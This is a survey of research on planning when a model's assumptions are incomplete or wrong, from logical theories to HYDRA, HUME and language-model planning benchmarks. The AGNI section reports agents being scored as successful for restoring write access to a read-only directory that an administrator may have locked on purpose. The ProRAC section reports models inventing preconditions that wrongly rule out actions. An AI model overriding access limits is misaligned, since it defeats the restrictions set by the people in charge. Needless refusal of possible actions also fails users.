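### Planning without assuming that unstated facts are false

Babaian and Schmolze, in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, define an open world as one that the planner's description covers correctly but incompletely. In their example, a warehouse robot may lift a box only if the box contains nothing fragile. Under the closed-world assumption, the robot would treat any box with no record of fragile contents as safe. Without that assumption, it would need a separate statement for each item that each box does not contain, which is impossible if new boxes can arrive.

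Their representation, PSIPLAN, uses general negative statements with exceptions:

```
[¬Box(c) ∨ ¬In(g, c) ∨ ¬Fragile(g)   except c = FragileStuff]
```

This means no box contains anything fragile, except possibly the box marked FragileStuff. When Box10 arrives with unknown contents, the program adds "c = Box10" to the exceptions. The robot can still prove that Box5 is safe to lift, without a list of all the boxes or their contents. It can't prove this for Box10, so it has to look inside.

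PSIPLAN improves on *local closed-world* (LCW) knowledge, an idea from Oren Etzioni and colleagues, which applies the closed-world assumption only to chosen parts of the world. For example, an agent may know of every fragile thing in box B. If its only record is of a vase, it can conclude that nothing else in B is fragile. But LCW statements don't allow exceptions. If the agent moves a cup into B and doesn't know whether the cup is fragile, it has to discard the whole statement, along with everything it knew about the other things in B. PSIPLAN would add an exception for the cup.

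PSIPLAN also requires caution where McCarthy wanted an agent to be confident. If someone might have blocked a car's tailpipe overnight, the program would have to add that car to its exceptions, and the driver would have to check the tailpipe.

Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001), in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, let the author of a model choose between caution and confidence for each condition. In their language, K, a fluent can be true, false or unknown, and there are two ways to write "not":

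```
executable move(X, Y) if not occupied(Y)     Y isn't known to be occupied
executable move(X, Y) if -occupied(Y)        Y is known to be unoccupied
```

The first line, which simplifies their own example, lets the robot go ahead until it has a reason not to. The second makes it check first. A planner for K can also look for *secure* plans, which reach the goal from every starting state that the description allows, however any uncertain effects turn out. These plans are hard to find. Deciding whether an ordinary plan of fixed length exists is NP-complete, while deciding whether a secure one exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than circumscription.

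All of these methods deal with *unchecked conditions*. If the definition of lifting didn't mention fragile contents, PSIPLAN's robot would lift the box with the wine in it, however accurately it kept track of the wine. Likewise, a secure plan is secure only against the possibilities in the description. Eiter and colleagues mention that a robot can sense whether a door is open only if its sensor works, which is the same problem as in the telephone book example.

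### A programme about broken assumptions

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) addressed the other case, in which the model is wrong. In *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA invited proposals for systems that could cope with novel situations, which it defined as ones that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". According to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), the programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023.

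DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. For its SAIL-ON program, it therefore planned to have some teams write software that generated novelties and other teams build the agents, and it wanted novelties that the agents' builders couldn't easily predict. The tests of elaboration tolerance on the river puzzle didn't separate these roles.

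The call for proposals included a draft classification of novelties, with a request for corrections. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), whose work SAIL-ON partly funded, used eight types of novelty in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. Their system, HYDRA, played three games: CartPole++, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart; ScienceBirds, a version of Angry Birds; and PogoStick, a crafting task in a version of Minecraft.

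| Type of novelty | Example | HYDRA's results |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The cart becomes heavier | Detected and adapted |
| Class | An unfamiliar kind of bird appears | Detected |
| Action | None in these games | Not tested |
| Interaction | Red birds can pass through platforms | Detected |
| Activity | Platforms move up and down | Neither shown |
| Constraint | Gravity changes | Detected and adapted |
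| Goal | None in these games | Not tested |
| Process | A storm affects the birds' flight | Neither shown |

(The results are for the type as a whole, in at least one game, and not necessarily for the example.)

A novelty differs slightly from a qualification. Some novelties help the agent, and Mohan and colleagues count only lasting changes as novelties, distinguishing them from ordinary uncertainty and outliers. A potato found once in a tailpipe would be an outlier. Their experiments also allow only one novelty per trial, which starts between two games and then persists.

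### How HYDRA repairs its model

HYDRA plans in PDDL+, a language in which actions have preconditions and effects, much as in STRIPS. PDDL+ can also represent events and continuous processes outside the agent's control, such as a bird's flight. The CartPole++ model includes the cart's mass, the pole's length and the strength of gravity. The experimenters might make the cart ten times heavier without telling the agent.

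HYDRA first predicts what should happen by simulating its plan in the model. It then carries out the plan and compares the observed states with the predicted ones:

```
C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ · ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖      0 < γ < 1

n   number of steps observed
```

The factor γ gives less weight to later states because small errors build up over time. The designer sets a threshold for C (0.009 in CartPole++), and HYDRA searches for a change to the model when C exceeds it.

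The designer has also listed the values that HYDRA may adjust, with a step size for each. For each candidate change, HYDRA simulates the *old* plan in the altered model and recalculates C against what it actually observed. The search favours candidates that have a low C and few steps, and it ends when C falls below the threshold. In one run with the heavy cart, it ended with

```
mass of cart       1 → 10, in nine steps of 1
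all other values   unchanged
C                  0.0068
```

HYDRA then replans with the repaired model. If the repair was wrong, the next comparison may trigger another search. When the experimenters made the agent's pushes four times stronger, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair based on a single game and corrected it after later games.

Changing several values at once makes the search very large, so a version called *focused repair* changes only one value in each candidate. With the heavy cart, this reduced the search time from 19 seconds to an average of 1.34 seconds. Mohan and colleagues justify the restriction with an argument from machine fault diagnosis that if parts fail independently, a single fault is far more likely than two at once.

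This argument is weaker when there are many possible faults. In the earlier example of a boat with 500 possible obstacles, about 77% of blocked crossings would have exactly one obstacle. A program that looked for only one would be wrong in almost a quarter of them.

### What it detected and how fast it recovered

In CartPole++, the agent played 30 games in each of ten trials, and the cart became heavier after the seventh game. HYDRA's reward fell to about 40% of the maximum, then returned to about 100% in as few as six games. The same planner without repair didn't recover. The reward of a deep reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error and had no explicit model, fell to about 20% and took 300 games to reach about 40%.

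Doubling gravity hardly affected HYDRA's performance and didn't trigger any repairs, so the agent carried on successfully with a false model. When gravity was about eight times normal, HYDRA repeatedly tried and failed to repair its model, because no agent could have controlled the cart.

In ScienceBirds, stronger gravity made the birds fall short. HYDRA's performance recovered by the 28th of 30 games, but the time needed to find the right repair varied a lot between the five trials. In PogoStick, the novelty was an advantage, because trees yielded two to five times as many logs as usual. HYDRA corrected its model after one game and found shorter plans, which raised its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000. Modular-E's rule for unexplained failures wouldn't help here, since nothing has failed, whereas HYDRA responds to a difference from its model in either direction.

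HYDRA can also reorder its tasks without finding out what went wrong. In one ScienceBirds level, hitting the lower pig first collapsed a platform, and the falling blocks then protected the other pig. HYDRA moved the first task on its list to the end and won about half its games, while the version that kept the original order stopped winning. Reordering can thus get an agent past an obstacle it cannot describe.

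Mohan and colleagues ran the recovery experiments on novelties that they expected HYDRA to detect and adapt to, so the results don't show how it would handle changes others chose. The detection results are more mixed. One of HYDRA's monitors in ScienceBirds compares the reward for each shot with the reward a neural network predicted. The researchers measured how well the size of the error separates altered games from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds and 0.87 when a butterfly restored the pigs' health. For five of the nine novelties, including the storm, it scored between 0.53 and 0.55. Another monitor, which looks for unfamiliar objects, mistook a new orange bird for a red one.

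The 2023 version of HYDRA corrects numeric values that its model already contains but doesn't change the rules. Adding and removing preconditions is left to future work. An *unlisted condition*, such as glue, may make a prediction fail and start the search for a repair, but the search can't add the missing rule. It may find no change that brings C below the threshold, or it may settle on a change to the wrong value, much as Modular-E attributes a failure to a breakdown when the real cause is a potato.

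### Looking for omissions before a failure

HYDRA can discover that its model is wrong only after acting on it. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is sometimes too late, because a plan can go wrong without any action failing. For example, a robot that wrongly assumes a burger is chicken can heat and serve it without noticing a problem.

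Their system, HUME, compares the goal with its model to find out which objects, properties and effects are missing. A language model then suggests hypotheses to fill the gaps, and most of them come with a condition under which the robot can check them. These examples are slightly simplified:

```
h1   There is a plate in fridge2.            check at the open fridge
h2   If h1 is true, the plate is orange.     check while holding the plate
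h3   Pressing button1 turns on the           check from the kitchen
     kitchen light.
```

The planner treats each hypothesis as unknown and includes the checks in the plan. If a hypothesis turns out to be false, HUME records this, generates new ones and plans again. It therefore distinguishes what it has assumed from what it has observed, which circumscription doesn't. (If the language model gives no way to check a hypothesis, HUME simply assumes that it is true.)

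HUME can add new terms to its model, so it can reduce the number of *inexpressible conditions*. But it adds hypotheses to make a goal reachable, and none of its three kinds of hypothesis is a missing precondition. In its example definition of picking something up, the robot must have an empty hand and be in the same place as the object. If somebody had glued the plate to the shelf, this definition would still allow the robot to pick it up, so no hypothesis would be needed to make that step possible.

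*EvolvingBrain* (2026) describes agents that do write down missing preconditions. They keep notes in English on prerequisites, on how to check that an action worked and on what to do if it didn't, and revise these notes over several rounds. Because the notes are in English, an agent can mention rowlocks without anyone first defining a predicate for them. In tests with three language models in two game worlds, raising the limit from one round of revision to three increased success rates by 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points. Kimi-K3's success rate in Minecraft, for example, rose from 75.3% to 79.4%. These gains come from revising all the notes, not just those on prerequisites.

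### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Their program, AGNI, takes a task that GPT-5.5 has solved, identifies an unstated assumption behind the solution, and changes the computer so that the assumption no longer holds. For instance, if the solution saved a file in a certain directory, AGNI might make that directory read-only. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails and another one works. AGNI thus produces qualifications automatically, each specific to a plan that used to succeed.

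On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the tasks were altered. GPT-5.5, the strongest of them on the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. It had an advantage because AGNI discarded any altered task that GPT-5.5 never solved.

When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, with no advice on how to deal with it, the models regained an average of 71.7% of what they had lost. This resembles McCarthy's example of the lost ticket, in which someone else supplies the new fact and the program only has to replan. Without the description, an agent has to work out the fact for itself, and models that were equally good at noticing a change differed in what they did next:

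| Share of attempts in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

(GPT-5.5 also did the labelling for these figures.) The agents that adapted poorly more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

Ordinary training on such tasks raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones. When altered tasks made up half the training set, the model succeeded on 27.6% to 29.5% of new altered tasks and did about as well as before on the originals.

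AGNI counts an attempt as a success if the agent completes the task. Singh and colleagues give restoring write access to the read-only directory as an example of adapting. But on a real computer, an administrator may have made that directory read-only on purpose. An agent that knows only that it couldn't save the file can't tell a fault from a deliberate restriction, and AGNI rewards it for getting past either one. Singh and colleagues suggest that later tests could check whether agents respect limits on access.

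### Comparison with the logical theories

| | Logical theories of action | HYDRA | HUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a revision | A new sentence, or an observation that contradicts the theory | A large enough difference from the prediction, an unfamiliar object or an unexpected reward | A goal that the model can't reach, or a hypothesis that fails its check |
| What can change | Which exceptions the program assumes; a person can add anything the language can express | Listed values, in fixed steps, and the order of tasks | Objects, properties and effects of actions |
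| Who supplies the new fact | Usually a person | A search through the designer's list | A language model, subject to the robot's checks |
| How researchers measure success | Whether the expected conclusions follow | Scores before and after the change | How well robots carry out tasks, in simulation and in real rooms |

The first row omits a practical difference between Modular-E and HYDRA. Modular-E treats any contradiction as evidence of a missing cause, which works because the observations in its examples are always correct. HYDRA's sensors and simulations are never exact, so someone must choose a threshold below which disagreement is ignored. A threshold of 0.009 suits CartPole++, where the model is accurate. ScienceBirds uses a different formula and a threshold of 10. Raising the threshold reduces repairs triggered by noise but makes HYDRA more likely to miss small changes.

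The logical theories and the planners also differ in what they guarantee. Thielscher could prove his theory's predictions about the glued block, given the rule about glue. Mohan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not guarantee that HYDRA will find a repair or that a repair it finds will be correct, but HYDRA can discover the cart's new mass without being given it.

These similarities are not good evidence that McCarthy influenced the planners that repair their models. The HYDRA paper doesn't cite him. Mohan and colleagues trace their approach to automated diagnosis, in which a program works out which part of a machine is faulty. One of them, Johan de Kleer, was a pioneer of that field. The closest work they cite to the logical tradition is a 2010 paper by Eiter and others about updating a description of actions with new statements, and they contrast it with HYDRA, which learns from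 observations. They also cite Drew McDermott, of the Yale shooting problem, but as first author of the report that defined PDDL, the language that PDDL+ extends. DARPA's summary of earlier attempts to deal with novelty covers expert systems, case-based reasoning, transfer learning and deep learning, but not nonmonotonic logic.

The connection is much clearer for planning with unknown facts. Eiter and colleagues credit McCarthy with the idea of treating planning as a problem in logic, and they discuss the situation calculus and the Causal Calculator as predecessors of K.

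### Somebody still has to define the possible repairs

A program that uses circumscription can assume or withdraw only the exceptions its axioms mention. Similarly, HYDRA can change only the values on its list, which for ScienceBirds are gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' health. If a storm blows the birds off course, HYDRA can't add wind to its model. Some change to gravity or speed might match the flights observed so far, but it would give wrong predictions once the storm had passed.

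HUME's language model can suggest objects and effects that no designer thought of, but only in the three forms HUME accepts. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) combines planning with trial-and-error learning, so that a robot can discover new operators (the actions its planner uses) and learn how to carry them out.

Mohan and colleagues restricted HYDRA to adjusting a few values, usually one at a time, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of adjustable values. This growth makes it hard to get around the limit by making every value in the model adjustable. The designer now has to list everything in the model that could turn out to be wrong, instead of everything that could stop an action, and this list must also be short enough to use.

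## Language models on McCarthy's variants and on unstated preconditions

McCarthy held that English tolerates elaboration well among people who share background knowledge, but he didn't manage to write axioms that tolerated it as well. Language models take English as input and have learned much background knowledge from text. Researchers can therefore test part of his claim by giving a model the modified puzzle in English and checking its answer.

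In the variant with an oar on each bank, a solver has to *recall* that a rowboat needs oars and *notice* that this boat starts with only one, so two people can't row across yet. It then has to *revise* the whole plan so that somebody fetches the second oar before the usual eleven crossings begin. A program may be able to do one of these things but not the others, and most tests measure only one or two of them.

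### Seventeen river crossings in English

Ishay and Lee, in *LLM+AL* (January 2025), gave several language models seventeen problems from McCarthy's list. They also built a system that divides the work between a language model and a logical reasoner:

1. The language model chooses names for the objects, properties and actions in the English text, and writes down the relevant facts, including common-sense ones.
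2. It translates these facts into BC+, an action language related to the one CCalc uses. The prompt explains the syntax and gives several sample translations.
3. The reasoner runs the resulting program and searches for a plan.
4. If something goes wrong, the language model revises the program in light of the reasoner's output.

| System | Problems solved, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 |
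| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 |
| o1-preview | 7 |
| LLM+AL, unaided | 7 |
| LLM+AL, after manual corrections | 17 |

The models' most telling error was to repeat the standard solution after the puzzle had changed. In the oar variant, that solution fails on the first crossing because it puts two people in a boat with one oar. The models surely knew that rowing takes oars, so they failed either to notice that this mattered or to revise the solution.

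Some variants can't expose this error. If there is a bridge or an island, the old eleven crossings still get everyone across, so a model that ignored the new sentence would still produce a valid plan. Its answer would be wrong only if the question asked for the shortest plan. Variants that make the old plan impossible are more informative, including those with no solution, such as the one in which the missionaries can't row.

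LLM+AL needed an average of 3.1 manual corrections per problem on the ten problems it didn't solve alone. Once the rules were right, the reasoner found the answers, so the weak point was the translation from English. Feedback from the reasoner helps with only some translation errors, such as bad syntax or rules so strict that no plan exists. If the language model leaves out the rule about oars, the reasoner still returns a plan, with no sign of a mistake. A person who knows the puzzle then has to read the rules and repair them, which is what McCarthy called brain surgery.

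*LLM+AL* describes one of the seventeen problems inconsistently. Its table lists five pairs and a boat that holds three, but according to its appendix, Ishay and Lee used six pairs. Five pairs can cross and six can't, so a correct answer to one version is wrong for the other.

All four language models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's strongest models are several generations ahead of them, so these scores are not an upper bound on what current models can do with McCarthy's list.

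### Six pairs in a boat for three

The limit of five pairs came up again in a public dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. In one puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs, and three people when there are more.

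The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle at large enough sizes, and results were worst on river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and three seats, so every model had to score zero. This is correct and follows from the result for missionaries and cannibals, with agents as the missionaries and actors as the cannibals. If actors outnumbered agents on a bank with at least one agent, some actor there would lack their own agent, which breaks the rule. So any plan that is safe for the actors would also be safe for the missionaries,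 and Lee had already verified with CCalc that no plan exists for six missionaries and six cannibals.

Lawsen went further and wrote that the models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". He gave no evidence for this, since the only puzzle he ran was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. A model would score zero on an impossible crossing whether it recognised the impossibility or wrote an illegal plan. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and Lawsen never intended it as a genuine rebuttal. The point about six pairs is still correct.

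It doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and two seats, which is the same size as the original puzzle and also takes eleven crossings. The usual solution still works, but only if the right people are in the boat. The first four crossings move only cannibals (here, actors), and it doesn't matter which. On the fifth, two agents cross, and they must be the agents of the two actors already on the far bank. Otherwise, an agent stays behind with somebody else's actor.

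Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude's river-crossing solutions were valid only up to about the fourth move. A model that reused the missionaries' solution and ignored the names would go wrong at this point. The match may be a coincidence, because other openings are possible. Shojaee and colleagues instead suggest that the model fails because large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but that hardly explains a failure with three pairs.

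Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used only solvable puzzles. For a boat with k seats and N pairs, the condition is

```
k ≥ 4    or    N ≤ 2k − 1
```

The second part is the limit that Amarel's argument gives for missionaries and cannibals. They ran each combination ten times, with two to four seats and two to a hundred pairs. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with a hundred pairs and four seats. It used the most text and succeeded least often with three seats and four or five pairs, especially five, a case McCarthy wrongly believed to be impossible.

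The number of crossings is a poor guide to difficulty here. With a four-seat boat, any number of pairs can cross by repeating one routine, so the solver only has to find that routine to move a hundred pairs, even though this takes 197 crossings. No such routine works for five pairs with a three-seat boat, and the solver has to find the move that seems to go backwards, which people also tend to miss.

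Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the better results to the removal of impossible puzzles. But they also used a different model, Gemini, which had little difficulty with the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair one that Claude failed to solve. In explaining the peak at five pairs, they mistakenly say that puzzles with more than five pairs and three seats have a broader range of solutions, although by their own condition these puzzles have none.

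*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises the interpretation of such results for favouring a more exciting hypothesis over simple explanations. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, also objected that a language model with a simple code interpreter can do what the model alone can't. This matters for McCarthy's puzzle because a program can easily do the search. But a model that can write and run code still has to translate the English text into the right rules, and LLM+AL needed help with that step.

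The dispute concerns only changes to two numbers, with every rule stated in the prompt. It shows that a larger puzzle may be easier and that testers should check that a puzzle has a solution before giving it to a model. It leaves open how the models would do with an added oar, a leak or a bridge.

### Preconditions in plain sight

It helps to know whether a model follows stated preconditions before asking whether it can supply missing ones. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) presents fifty planning tasks written in English, each with a hidden formal model that determines whether an action is possible. The tasks include stacking blocks, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and moving hospital patients between beds. The text states every requirement, for example that a server must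 have room for more traffic.

In the *offline* version, the language model reads the task and returns a complete plan. In the *online* version, it acts one step at a time and can check the current state at any time, but an impossible action ends the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online need not be harder, because an agent can retrieve the full description with four calls, make the same plan it would have made offline, and carry it out within the call limit.

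They ran 1,800 attempts with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, using six ways of prompting and three agent designs:

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the 40 solvable tasks | 31 solved (GPT-4o) | 16 solved (GPT-4o) |
| Failures that included an impossible action | 89% | 84% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 attempts | 10 of 120 attempts |

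The online agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised looking when unsure. Any preconditions they missed were at worst *unchecked conditions*, because the model had access to the rule and could have looked up the facts. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic left the number of impossible actions almost unchanged, since the critic read the same history and couldn't look at the state. It also caused more attempts to run out of calls.

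Ten of the fifty tasks have no solution, usually because of one small change, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. They deliberately test whether models recognise an unsolvable problem, which Shojaee and colleagues had tested only by accident. The models recognised the impossibility in 8.9% of attempts, and more than half of the offline successes came from a single task. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. So they nearly always assumed that a plan existed, much as circumscription assumes that nothing prevents an action. Unlike circumscription, they usually kept the assumption even when the stated facts refuted it.

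Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods were designed for such models. By October 2026 all four were old and much weaker than the best available. The team mentions an earlier test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems. The study is good evidence that clever prompting doesn't make a weak planner reliable, but it reveals little about the strongest current models. It also doesn't measure recovery, because one mistake ends the attempt before the agent can respond to the obstacle it has hit.

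### Preconditions that the model invents

A language model can also make the opposite error. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) has models answer questions about what happens after a sequence of actions, such as whether a crate is clear once a truck has moved. The model receives one action at a time, checks whether its preconditions hold, and writes out the new state of every object, which it uses for the next step. After the last action, it compares the question with the final state.

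They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on three sets of problems, with sequences of up to nineteen actions. The method usually helped the larger models. In a domain about satellites, for instance, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether actions were possible rose from about 76% to 95%. The results for GPT-4o-mini were mixed, and in some domains it did better without the method. (Wu and Liu corrected wrong answers in one of the benchmarks after reading the models' responses, but couldn't check every item.)

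Wu and Liu also describe two kinds of error involving preconditions. Sometimes a model didn't recognise that all of an action's preconditions were satisfied. At other times it added a precondition that wasn't in the description, and so ruled out a possible action. GPT-4o-mini did this especially often, though they give no counts.

They connect both errors with the qualification problem, but the connection is loose because the list of preconditions in these exercises is complete by convention. A model that adds to it behaves like the person who objects to the river puzzle because the boat might leak. Outside a puzzle, the extra condition might be worth checking. The model errs when it concludes that the action is impossible because some obstacle is conceivable. Such a model can recall obstacles, but it doesn't reliably separate those that apply from those that merely could.

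Oka (2025) tried to test this kind of sorting in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are happening, including a car breakdown, train delays, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa in bloom. The model has to decide which of these affect the route to the library. The same prompt then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor wants to go on to a museum by train, so the train delays, which didn't affect the trip to the library, become relevant.

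GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored well on a 60-point scale for qualities such as relevance and flexibility. Small open models varied more. This is mild evidence that the larger models could notice when a fact became relevant. But the test used only one scenario, with five attempts per model. The prompt also listed the facts and asked which ones mattered, which is help a model wouldn't get when facing a real obstacle.

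### A microwave that nobody could switch on

Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, used a language model to fill gaps in a conventional planner's model. If the planner finds a plan, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reviews it for lapses of common sense. If the planner finds no plan, Claude looks for something missing from the planner's model. The system stores each repair for reuse.

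In one test, a robot had to heat a bowl of soup and put it back on the kitchen counter. Bachner and Gamliel removed the action that starts the microwave, and the planner correctly reported that the task was impossible. Given a general request to look for missing actions or preconditions, Claude found that nothing in the planner's model could make "the microwave is on" true, and proposed an action for turning it on.

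It also suggested a plan, which Bachner and Gamliel call complete and correct:

```
move to the microwave → open the door → put the soup in
    → turn on the microwave → wait → take the soup out → close the door
```

As printed, this plan starts the microwave with its door open and never returns to the counter. Claude had identified the missing action but hadn't produced a consistent plan around it. The full system is safer because it adds the new action to the model and has the planner plan again. But if the model doesn't require a closed door, the planner may leave the door open too.

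In another test, the robot had to fetch a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. Two conventional planners found seven-step plans that left the fridge open. Claude's plan had eight steps because it also closed the fridge. The language model thus avoided a harm that planners miss when the goal doesn't mention it. When Bachner and Gamliel added a small reward for a closed fridge, a conventional planner also chose the eight-step plan.

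Despite the title, neither example is a missing precondition in the strict sense. The microwave model already stated that heating requires the microwave to be on, and closing the fridge isn't necessary for anything else in the task. The difference affects how a system can discover the gap, because a missing action makes the planner fail and triggers the search for a repair, while a missing precondition lets the planner return a flawed plan. Only the review of the finished plan could then catch the error, and the reviewer would have to think of the condition without a failure to prompt it.

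The abstract reports higher success rates than a planner achieves alone, but these two cases are demonstrations and don't provide a success rate. They show that a 2025 model could propose new vocabulary when a gap blocked the goal, which none of the logical theories could do for an *inexpressible condition*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is newer than the models in the other precondition studies, but much weaker than the strongest models available in late 2026.

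### Changing one step and changing the plan

There is some evidence that checking a single action and reasoning about a whole task are different skills. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families 1,040 questions of eight types. They then asked which statistical model best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best fit had two abilities, which combine by multiplication:

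```
probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

θ₁, θ₂    the language model's two abilities
b₁, b₂    how difficult the question is for each ability
σ         a function that rises from 0 to 1
```

Because the two abilities are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging whether something can ever become true, and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. In the variant with an oar on each bank, every successful plan must at some point have both oars in the boat. A solver that misses this can check each crossing correctly and still never find a plan.

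Larger models and longer reasoning improved the checking of single actions but hardly improved the other ability. A prompt that asked for reasoning about the whole route helped some models and hurt others. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, against 50% for the models' own stated judgements, so the internal states contained some relevant information that the stated judgements didn't reflect.

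The largest models in this study had 27 billion parameters. The strongest systems now available are far more capable, and the second ability may have improved in them.

The most recent evidence on noticing and revising comes from the altered computer tasks of Singh and colleagues, where the two abilities nearly coincided in GPT-5.5 but not in Grok-4.20. However, both models could discover the obstacle by running into it. McCarthy's variants require realising beforehand that the usual plan won't work, which is harder.

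The evidence is strongest for recalling. Models readily propose obstacles and missing steps, sometimes too many. Noticing an obstacle depends on the model and on whether a question or a failure draws attention to it. The evidence is weakest for consistent revision, because most tests that require a complete new plan used models that are now out of date.

A fairer test would measure all three abilities on the same obstacle, such as a missing oar. In one session, a tester could ask the model what might stop a rowboat from crossing. In a second, the tester could describe the river bank, mention among other details that somebody has carried one oar to the far side, and ask whether two people can row across now. In a third, the tester could give the same description, ask only for a plan to get everyone across, and run the plan through a simulator. A model that passes the first two tests and fails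 the third can name the obstacle and recognize its effect when asked, but can't yet be relied on to account for it in a plan.
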